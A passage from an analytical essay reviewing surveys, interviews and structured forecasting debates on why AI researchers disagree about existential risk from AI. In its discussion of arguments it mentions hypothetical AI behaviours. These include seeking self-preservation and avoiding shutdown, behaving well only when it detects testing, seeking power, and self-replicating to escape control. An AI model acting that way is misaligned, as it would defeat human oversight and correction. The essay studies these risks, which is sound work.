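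They say what would count against their view. They accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives within a decade, and a footnote quotes them as saying that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Astrologers, as Thagard described them, never offered such conditions. The AI 2027 team moved its dates when the evidence changed, but it didn't specify a result that would make it give up its theory.

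### Exchanges in 2026

Bengio and LeCun were still arguing in early 2026. A blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), quotes an article about Bengio's remarks at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. The blogger thinks "goals vs. no goals" misdescribes the dispute with LeCun, and would rather ask how strongly AI systems optimize and how well people can constrain them. The post is weak evidence of what either man said, but Bengio's proposal is a natural response to instrumental convergence, since a system without goals needs no subgoals. LeCun's 2019 safeguards, by contrast, were terms in a machine's objective, so they apply only to machines with objectives.

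*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) tried to turn polarized arguments into practical strategies. Its goals are an environment in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that environment. A single team at the research organization RAND wrote it, so it doesn't show agreement between opponents, as the joint text did.

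### What podcast guests disagree about

Most skeptics and risk researchers never debate each other, but many have been on the same podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, compared the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's show from its first episode in 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented.

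The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same person. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. The researchers used the models to look for the premises responsible and pick out the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two people settled some other one first. The examples below, except the last, come from LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's interviews.

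| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI, like a spam filter | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
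| Value | Human extinction would be terrible | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, moral values for about one in nine, and definitions for the small remainder. Koçak and her co-authors note that a long collaboration between opposing forecasters came to a similar conclusion. Values mattered more when guests discussed AI companions, where a third of the disagreements were about what is good or desirable.

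People often leave their values unstated, so the models might have missed some moral disagreements. Koçak and colleagues reply that they looked for unstated premises, which made up 42.5 percent of the value premises they found. This weakens the objection, but it requires trusting a language model's inferences about what a guest left out.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many good AI systems to make recovery possible, while Yampolskiy thinks existential risks leave no second chance. Collier and Harms disagreed about much the same thing when they discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

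The study can't show how well either man would answer the other, because the researchers paired interviews that people had given separately. It does show that some arguments last. Six of the optimistic arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved, which is essentially the argument LeCun and Zador made in 2019.

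## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Most AI researchers have never published an opinion about AI catastrophe or debated anyone about it. Risk researchers often suspect that skeptical AI researchers don't know the argument they doubt. Surveys and interviews can partly check this. Multiple-choice answers reveal little about a person's reasons, so survey responses can rarely be placed on the scale for level of engagement. But they can show how many researchers have come across the basic ideas, and whether those who have are less skeptical.

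### Who knows the vocabulary

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure this directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9.3 percent were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey.

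The participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The last column shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
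| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals share subgoals such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
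| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which of many variables depend directly on each other | 41% |

The paper's abstract understates how familiar the experts were with instrumental convergence. It says only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the body of the paper 21 percent is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. If 63 percent had at most heard of the term, the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and some of the 63 percent had presumably heard of it.

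The participants also rated their agreement with nine statements. Field had used a language model to extract the most common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned them into statements. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI means AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
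|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
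| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43 percent thought the risks overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. That position is consistent, and it differs from the contempt that many popular dismissals express. The answers about AGI being too far away are probably the most outdated, since AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures by 2026.

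People who expected AIs to be mere tools were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. People who hold the second view expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

### What a weak correlation can show

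People who knew more about AI safety tended to be less skeptical. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

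This relationship is weak, although the paper calls it strong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, and 0.23 squared is about 5 percent. Suppose you picked two participants at random and bet that the one who knew more about instrumental convergence would be less inclined to call the risks overstated. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, you would win about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if you flipped a coin.

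The survey also had few respondents. The percentages reported for respondents' jobs fit 86 answers, not 111, which would mean that eight were safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores are possible for a group of seven but not for eight or ten. In a random sample of 86 people, a correlation of −0.23 is compatible with a true value from about −0.02 to −0.42. The 15 percent who knew about scalable oversight and still trusted the off switch were three or four people.

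The handful of safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. They surely knew the vocabulary, and they disagreed much more than anyone else that the risks are overstated. If they averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.2, a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity and doubt were unrelated within each group. The paper doesn't give the correlation without the safety researchers.

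The same problem affects the comparison about the off switch. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is so low that none of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, excluding them raises the rate of agreement among people who knew about it from 15 to about 22 percent. The remaining gap between 22 and 41 percent could be chance in groups this small.

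Even a solid correlation between familiarity and belief wouldn't show that ignorance causes doubt. People who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it, and the most worried may make it their job. People who find the idea silly probably won't study concepts such as coherent extrapolated volition. Both explanations could be partly true, and a survey that measures familiarity and belief at the same time can't separate them.

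Experts can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Over 40 percent of these experts barely knew the phrase "empirical risk minimization", though many of them have presumably trained models that way. 51 percent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least some had reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term.

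The academics and engineers were close to the safety researchers on that statement, but differed from them far more over whether people could turn off a badly behaved system. LeCun also moved from the first issue to the second in his 2019 argument with Russell. Teaching doubters the term "instrumental convergence" won't change many minds if their real disagreement is about control.

Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, and that the safety researchers were less familiar with its harder concepts, such as Markov random fields. This difference is small and is based on the same few people. But if unfamiliarity with AI safety counts against the doubters, this gap should count a little against the worried, because some of the best skeptical arguments, such as Belrose and Pope's, are about how training works.

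### Giving people something to read

An experiment can get around the problem of cause and effect by giving people the information and seeing whether they change their minds. Partway through the survey, the software randomly assigned each participant one of four passages:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarizes the worry about alignment
- an essay by Bill Joy warning about the dangers of technology, mostly other than AI
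- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction and served as a comparison

Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and which passage they had read made little difference. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that resist new arguments, and suggests that they may be defensive.

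That may be so, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each passage had about 22 readers, and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A short passage also gives readers little exposure to the arguments. Someone who read Joy's essay learned little about alignment, and nobody had a chance to raise an objection and hear the reply.

Some readers raised objections on the form. One wrote that you can't simply extend a trend, because Moore's law would eventually require transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Thorstad makes a similar point about growth curves in his paper on the singularity. Another reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." These readers may have kept their opinions because they had reasons, not because they were defensive.

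### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, explaining reasons to worry about advanced AI and asking what they thought. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. About 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent of AI alignment.

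Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Of the 95 researchers who gave an opinion, 55 called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid at some point in the conversation, so at least 18 said both.

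Those who rejected it gave several reasons:

- Developers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work.
- People will test systems and fix problems before releasing them.
- Designers won't give a system an objective that leads to this kind of trouble.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so AI may be no worse.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

The other argument was that highly intelligent systems would have an instrumental incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is also dangerous. Opinion was again split. The doubters mostly answered that nobody would design an objective with that effect, or that humans or other AI systems would be watching.

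These are substantive reasons, and most of them deny the Alignment Difficulty premise. A researcher who replies that testing will catch the problem engages the argument far more than one who just calls it science fiction. Risk researchers answer that a system may behave well in testing because it detects that it is being tested, but the published counts don't show how many doubters heard that answer or how they responded.

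Gates's data also allow a fairer test of whether ignorance causes doubt, because everyone had just heard the argument. By a rough calculation, 63 percent of those who had already heard of AI alignment accepted the alignment argument at some point, compared with 53 percent of those who hadn't. The groups had about 40 and 57 people, so the difference could be due to chance. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes the effect of having heard of the field as weak but fairly robust across the available data.

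Other differences looked larger. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of about 0.37, and those who rejected them had published less influential work on average. But Gates examined dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some will look strong by chance. One person also did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody fully double-checked it.

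The conversations seem to have affected people more than the reading passages did. Of 58 researchers asked whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 said yes. Five to six months later, 82 replied to a follow-up email, and 42 of them reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve said they had done something new at work as a result.

Those figures somewhat overstate the interviews' effect. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share would fall from 41 percent to 25 percent. People may also be polite to someone who has spent an hour talking to them, and a "lasting effect" could be anything from a new worry to a new objection. There was also no comparison group. Still, half is a lot for a single conversation, and it counts against the idea that AI researchers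 refuse to listen.

Whether researchers accepted the risk arguments depended heavily on whether they thought AGI was possible. Those who thought it would never arrive hardly ever accepted the arguments or reported changing their minds. But that belief wasn't always firm, since nine of the thirty people who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen also estimated when it would.

### Asking for a probability

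Katja Grace has led a much larger series of surveys for the research group AI Impacts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offered them $50, and received 2,778 responses. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.

Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", was 5 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. The median matches Carlsmith's original estimate, so the typical participant isn't clearly an AI risk skeptic. But readers can't tell from a single number which of Carlsmith's premises a person doubts.

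Participants read a short summary of Stuart Russell's argument about alignment, and 54 percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. About 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but participants didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now. When asked which of eleven traits some advanced AI systems would have by 2043, they rated taking action to gain power the least likely. Many of them seem to accept that alignment is hard but doubt that AI will seek power.

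Some skeptical AI researchers have therefore thought about the subject, and some of the worried ones are not specialists. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, while those who had thought about them a lot gave 9 percent. On a similar question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, both groups gave a median of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes, and those who had thought more gave a higher median for extremely good ones.

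The survey also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This is similar to the complaint that doubters are ignorant, but directed at people who are concerned. The question didn't say whose concerns it meant, so some respondents may have been thinking of the public's fear of robots. But telling someone like Carlsmith or Russell that they misunderstand AI research is a level 1 response unless it identifies the mistake.

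The probabilities deserve caution. One randomly chosen group gave a median 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another gave a median 10 percent chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error about the invasion of Poland, and here too naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

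### People who refuse to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required participants to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted researchers to analyze each risk carefully instead of guessing.

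His objection applies to the questions that assumed such machines, but the questions about future AI advances causing extinction didn't assume them and produced much the same median. His claim that most participants weren't doing a careful risk analysis is stronger. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Carlsmith at least tries to specify this in his report, so people who answer a survey without reading anything like it are judging a conclusion without having seen its premises.

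Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI doom. If so, she meets the rival-engagement test for a risk researcher, though critics who distrust the survey because of its funding from effective altruist groups may not be reassured.

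Refusals like Dietterich's could distort the evidence about who knows the argument. He evidently knows the debate well enough to recognize whose assumptions a question contains. If informed skeptics are especially likely to refuse such surveys, the results will overstate how closely doubt is tied to ignorance. Only about 20 participants in Field's survey knew about scalable oversight, so a few missing skeptics would matter.

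Nobody knows how common this is. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why, and only twelve did. Two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), declined because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

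Very worried people are also more likely to take part when they know the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5 percent before the event. The AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had averaged 16.2 percent on the question that the event's organizers adapted. The wording differed and more than two years had passed, but the Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, unlike most of the researchers.

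### Three percent

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the largest survey published in 2026, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analyzed answers collected from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They object to treating researchers as experts who can forecast catastrophe, so they asked an open question about the one thing that most worries people about AI. Only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. These results seem at first to contradict Grace's.

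O'Donovan and his co-authors present this as a corrective to the focus on speculative long-term risks. It shows that extinction isn't what most AI researchers worry about first. But someone who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and widespread misinformation is nearly certain could easily name misinformation as their main worry. The question measures priorities, so the answers are compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent.

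The 3 percent also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, and "disempowerment" at another 1 percent. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even combined, the three categories total only about 8 percent.

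A few of the answers show how respondents had thought about the danger. One researcher wasn't worried about a rogue superintelligence "like in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", but about how people use much stupider AI for their own benefit. This describes the priorities of present-harm critics well, but it addresses only the version of the catastrophe argument found in films. The question was about worries, so it would be unfair to expect a fuller argument.

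As in the 2022 interviews, researchers' answers varied with their beliefs about AGI. About half thought AGI inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent worried about existential risk or alignment and 2 percent about hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent. People who reject the Possibility premise have no need to examine the later ones, so their unfamiliarity with terms like "scalable oversight" may result from their skepticism. But their position depends heavily on rejecting that one premise.

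## Studies of structured exchange and persuasion

The AI researchers Gates interviewed spent at most an hour on the case for catastrophe, and the participants in Field's experiment read one passage. If skeptics doubt the argument mainly because they haven't examined it, several weeks of paid work on it should change some of their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has tried something like this twice.

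Its first attempt was a tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. They forecast several threats to humanity and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

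Some readers blamed a lack of engagement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. One participant who thought AI was underhyped admitted to being unprepared to argue with people who thought recent AI advances were hype. After so much time on LessWrong, this participant had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held that view.

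### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration. In this method, people who disagree work together, often under neutral moderators, to try to describe each other's views fairly and find evidence that would narrow their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The journal Risk Analysis later published an article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

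The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The institute expected the eleven people in the "concerned" group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from the staff of Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report.

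Open Philanthropy also paid for the project and recommended much of the skeptics' preparatory reading. The skeptics could question AI risk experts in three further sessions. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics had more to read, but they also chose to spend more time on their forecasts.

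All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' forecasts hardly changed, and the direction is unclear because their median rose while their average fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but little of that change can be attributed to the skeptics. Three of the six cited government and public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason.

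The sixth participant had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years. Permanent machine rule over billions of people wouldn't count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise. This participant may therefore have been as worried as before.

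No comparison group made the same forecasts without the discussions, so we can't tell how much the forecasts would have changed anyway. Small movements seem normal in projects like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent answered, in effect, "it's complicated".

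### Whether each side understood the other

Rosenberg and his co-authors wanted to know whether the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. During the calls, participants had to summarize their opponent's view. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the researchers compared the arguments people gave for their own side with those their opponents gave for it. The names below are aliases.

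| Argument | Someone who holds it | An opponent summarizing it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone is hard | "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard" (James) | "Killing everyone is _really_ hard" (Pascal) |
| The case for catastrophe is too theoretical | "thought experiments not evidence" (Gus) | "long lines of reasoning over several steps without any direct empirical evidence" (Stella) |
| Alignment is difficult | "Alignment is really hard for many reasons" (Ume) | "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable" (Kim) |
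| AI companies are careless | "The current labs on the forefront of AGI research are reckless" (Teshi) | "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't (because they aren't)" (Kim) |

When speaking for the concerned group, one skeptic, Blake, even imitated its irritation, writing that "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the skeptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss instrumental convergence.

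When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first claim on that group's own list. The claim was that many things, some of them unlikely, must go right for humanity to survive. This is a serious omission because the claim is close to the opposite of the skeptics' own starting point, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

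The concerned group's summary has gaps too. It leaves out the skeptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous, and their doubt that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. But the researchers condensed many short answers into these lists, and some participants understood more than the lists show. Quentin, from the concerned group, thought the skeptics' most interesting point was how long it may take to work AI into the economy. Wesley, also concerned, told Blake on a call that very few of the ways things could go "leave humans alive", so at least one skeptic had heard the claim missing from the skeptics' summary.

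Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. That seems right, though they judged the match themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it hadn't. A stricter test would mix both sides' summaries together and ask each side to guess which ones an opponent had written.

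Besides summarizing arguments, participants debated them. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, so an AI that cared nothing for humans might not bother to exterminate them. Xander, from the concerned group, argued that an AI would want the Earth's resources most before it had expanded into space. Riley added that its construction projects could kill people as a side effect.

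Some skeptics hoped that AI would absorb human values from its human training data. Stella argued that a system could copy people's behavior without copying what produces it, and then act quite differently in a new situation. Arguments like these, with objections and replies, are at level 4 on both sides.

The groups also agreed about more than their forecasts suggest. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm, such as halving the population, over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. They differed most over timing. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

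### The arithmetic of a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened.

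A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Let *U* be an existential catastrophe by 2100 and *C* the event in question. Anyone whose forecasts are consistent must satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*).

Your forecast today is the average of the forecasts you might make after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely each answer is. If you put the risk at 0.1 percent, you can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance that something will raise your forecast to 1 percent. So a very confident skeptic on any topic must expect their forecast not to change much.

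The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The researchers calculated its effect on all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, and Blake and Yael were the median pair.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
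|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers combined the two estimates in the last row by converting them to odds (about 0.18 and 0.46), multiplying these and taking the square root. The result, 0.285, corresponds to a probability of about 22 percent. The expected gap after the answer is known is therefore about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, which is 1.0 less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found a 5.35 percent reduction, and applied that percentage to the original gap.

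On either figure, answering the best question anyone found would leave about 95 percent of the disagreement in place. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael's forecast would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would barely move. Most of the expected reduction in disagreement comes from the more likely outcome, in which METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael worries less.

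The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake and raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. That is still far below where the concerned group started, and the median skeptic saw only a 1 percent chance that METR would find such abilities. James, another skeptic, thought that a positive finding might not mean much, because the abilities could be very weak and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

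Each group said it would learn most if people on its own side changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25 to 6 percent. The median skeptic's forecast wouldn't change. Gus, a skeptic, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so any change in forecast would depend on why they had changed their minds. The skeptics paid more attention to superforecasters, whose opinions meant less to the concerned group.

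The researchers' explanation is that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. A less charitable reading is that both sides trust only their friends.

None of these numbers are very reliable. Concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing people in two incidents, the second larger than the first, and their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such events was 37 percent. After about an hour on a similar question, the median estimate was 17 percent.

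### Distrust of long arguments

The skeptics' usual reason for not changing their minds was distrust of long theoretical arguments about the future. Blake said on a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Discussing many thought experiments at college had made Gus suspicious of all of them.

This could be a way to avoid the argument, since an objection that applies equally to every long argument doesn't identify a mistake in any of them. Szilard's nuclear chain reaction, for example, remained a theory until 1942, and a physicist who had refused out of caution to consider it before then would have been badly wrong.

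Distrust of theory also doesn't explain a forecast as low as 0.1 percent, which is itself a positive claim. The skeptics can reply that they rely on the historical record, in which humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and most things change slowly. But the concerned group can also cite history, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived on new continents. You can't choose between these precedents just by distrusting theory.

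Teshi, from the concerned group, noticed that the two sides were making similar calculations, one starting from what extinction requires and the other from what survival requires. To use invented numbers, if extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2 percent. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, humanity has a 51 percent chance of surviving and a 49 percent chance of dying out. Each step looks reasonable in both calculations, so people have to argue about what the steps really are.

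Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how much the distrust of long arguments proves. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, since trusting only this one might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because people who expect something unprecedented need a theory of why the future won't resemble the past, while their opponents can point out that it has never happened.

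The first reader accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when the people making them have no alternative. If an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The superforecasters also had little to lose by moving to 2 or 3 percent, while AI safety researchers have a lot invested in being right.

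That is a good argument for lowering the concerned group's confidence, though it depends on whether skill at predicting elections and wars a year ahead carries over to AI in 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues note that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technology well that far ahead.

These skeptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments looks like engagement, because they also raised specific objections. They argued that deception and violence have drawbacks for an AI, that it would need much better robots, and that people would respond to early dangers. They also named evidence that would worry them. A skeptic who says only that long arguments are unreliable is avoiding the subject, even if the objection sounds respectable.

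### Whether forecasters have revised since 2023

The skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, but people don't always know what will change their minds. For example, the concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published new forecasts from the original 22, but it has published results for similar people. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple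 rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly was therefore sound on most subjects, but it failed on AI. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to the institute's figures, as reported by Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, while the experts had given them 24.6 percent.

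Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. This counts against the skeptics on the Possibility premise, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could stop them.

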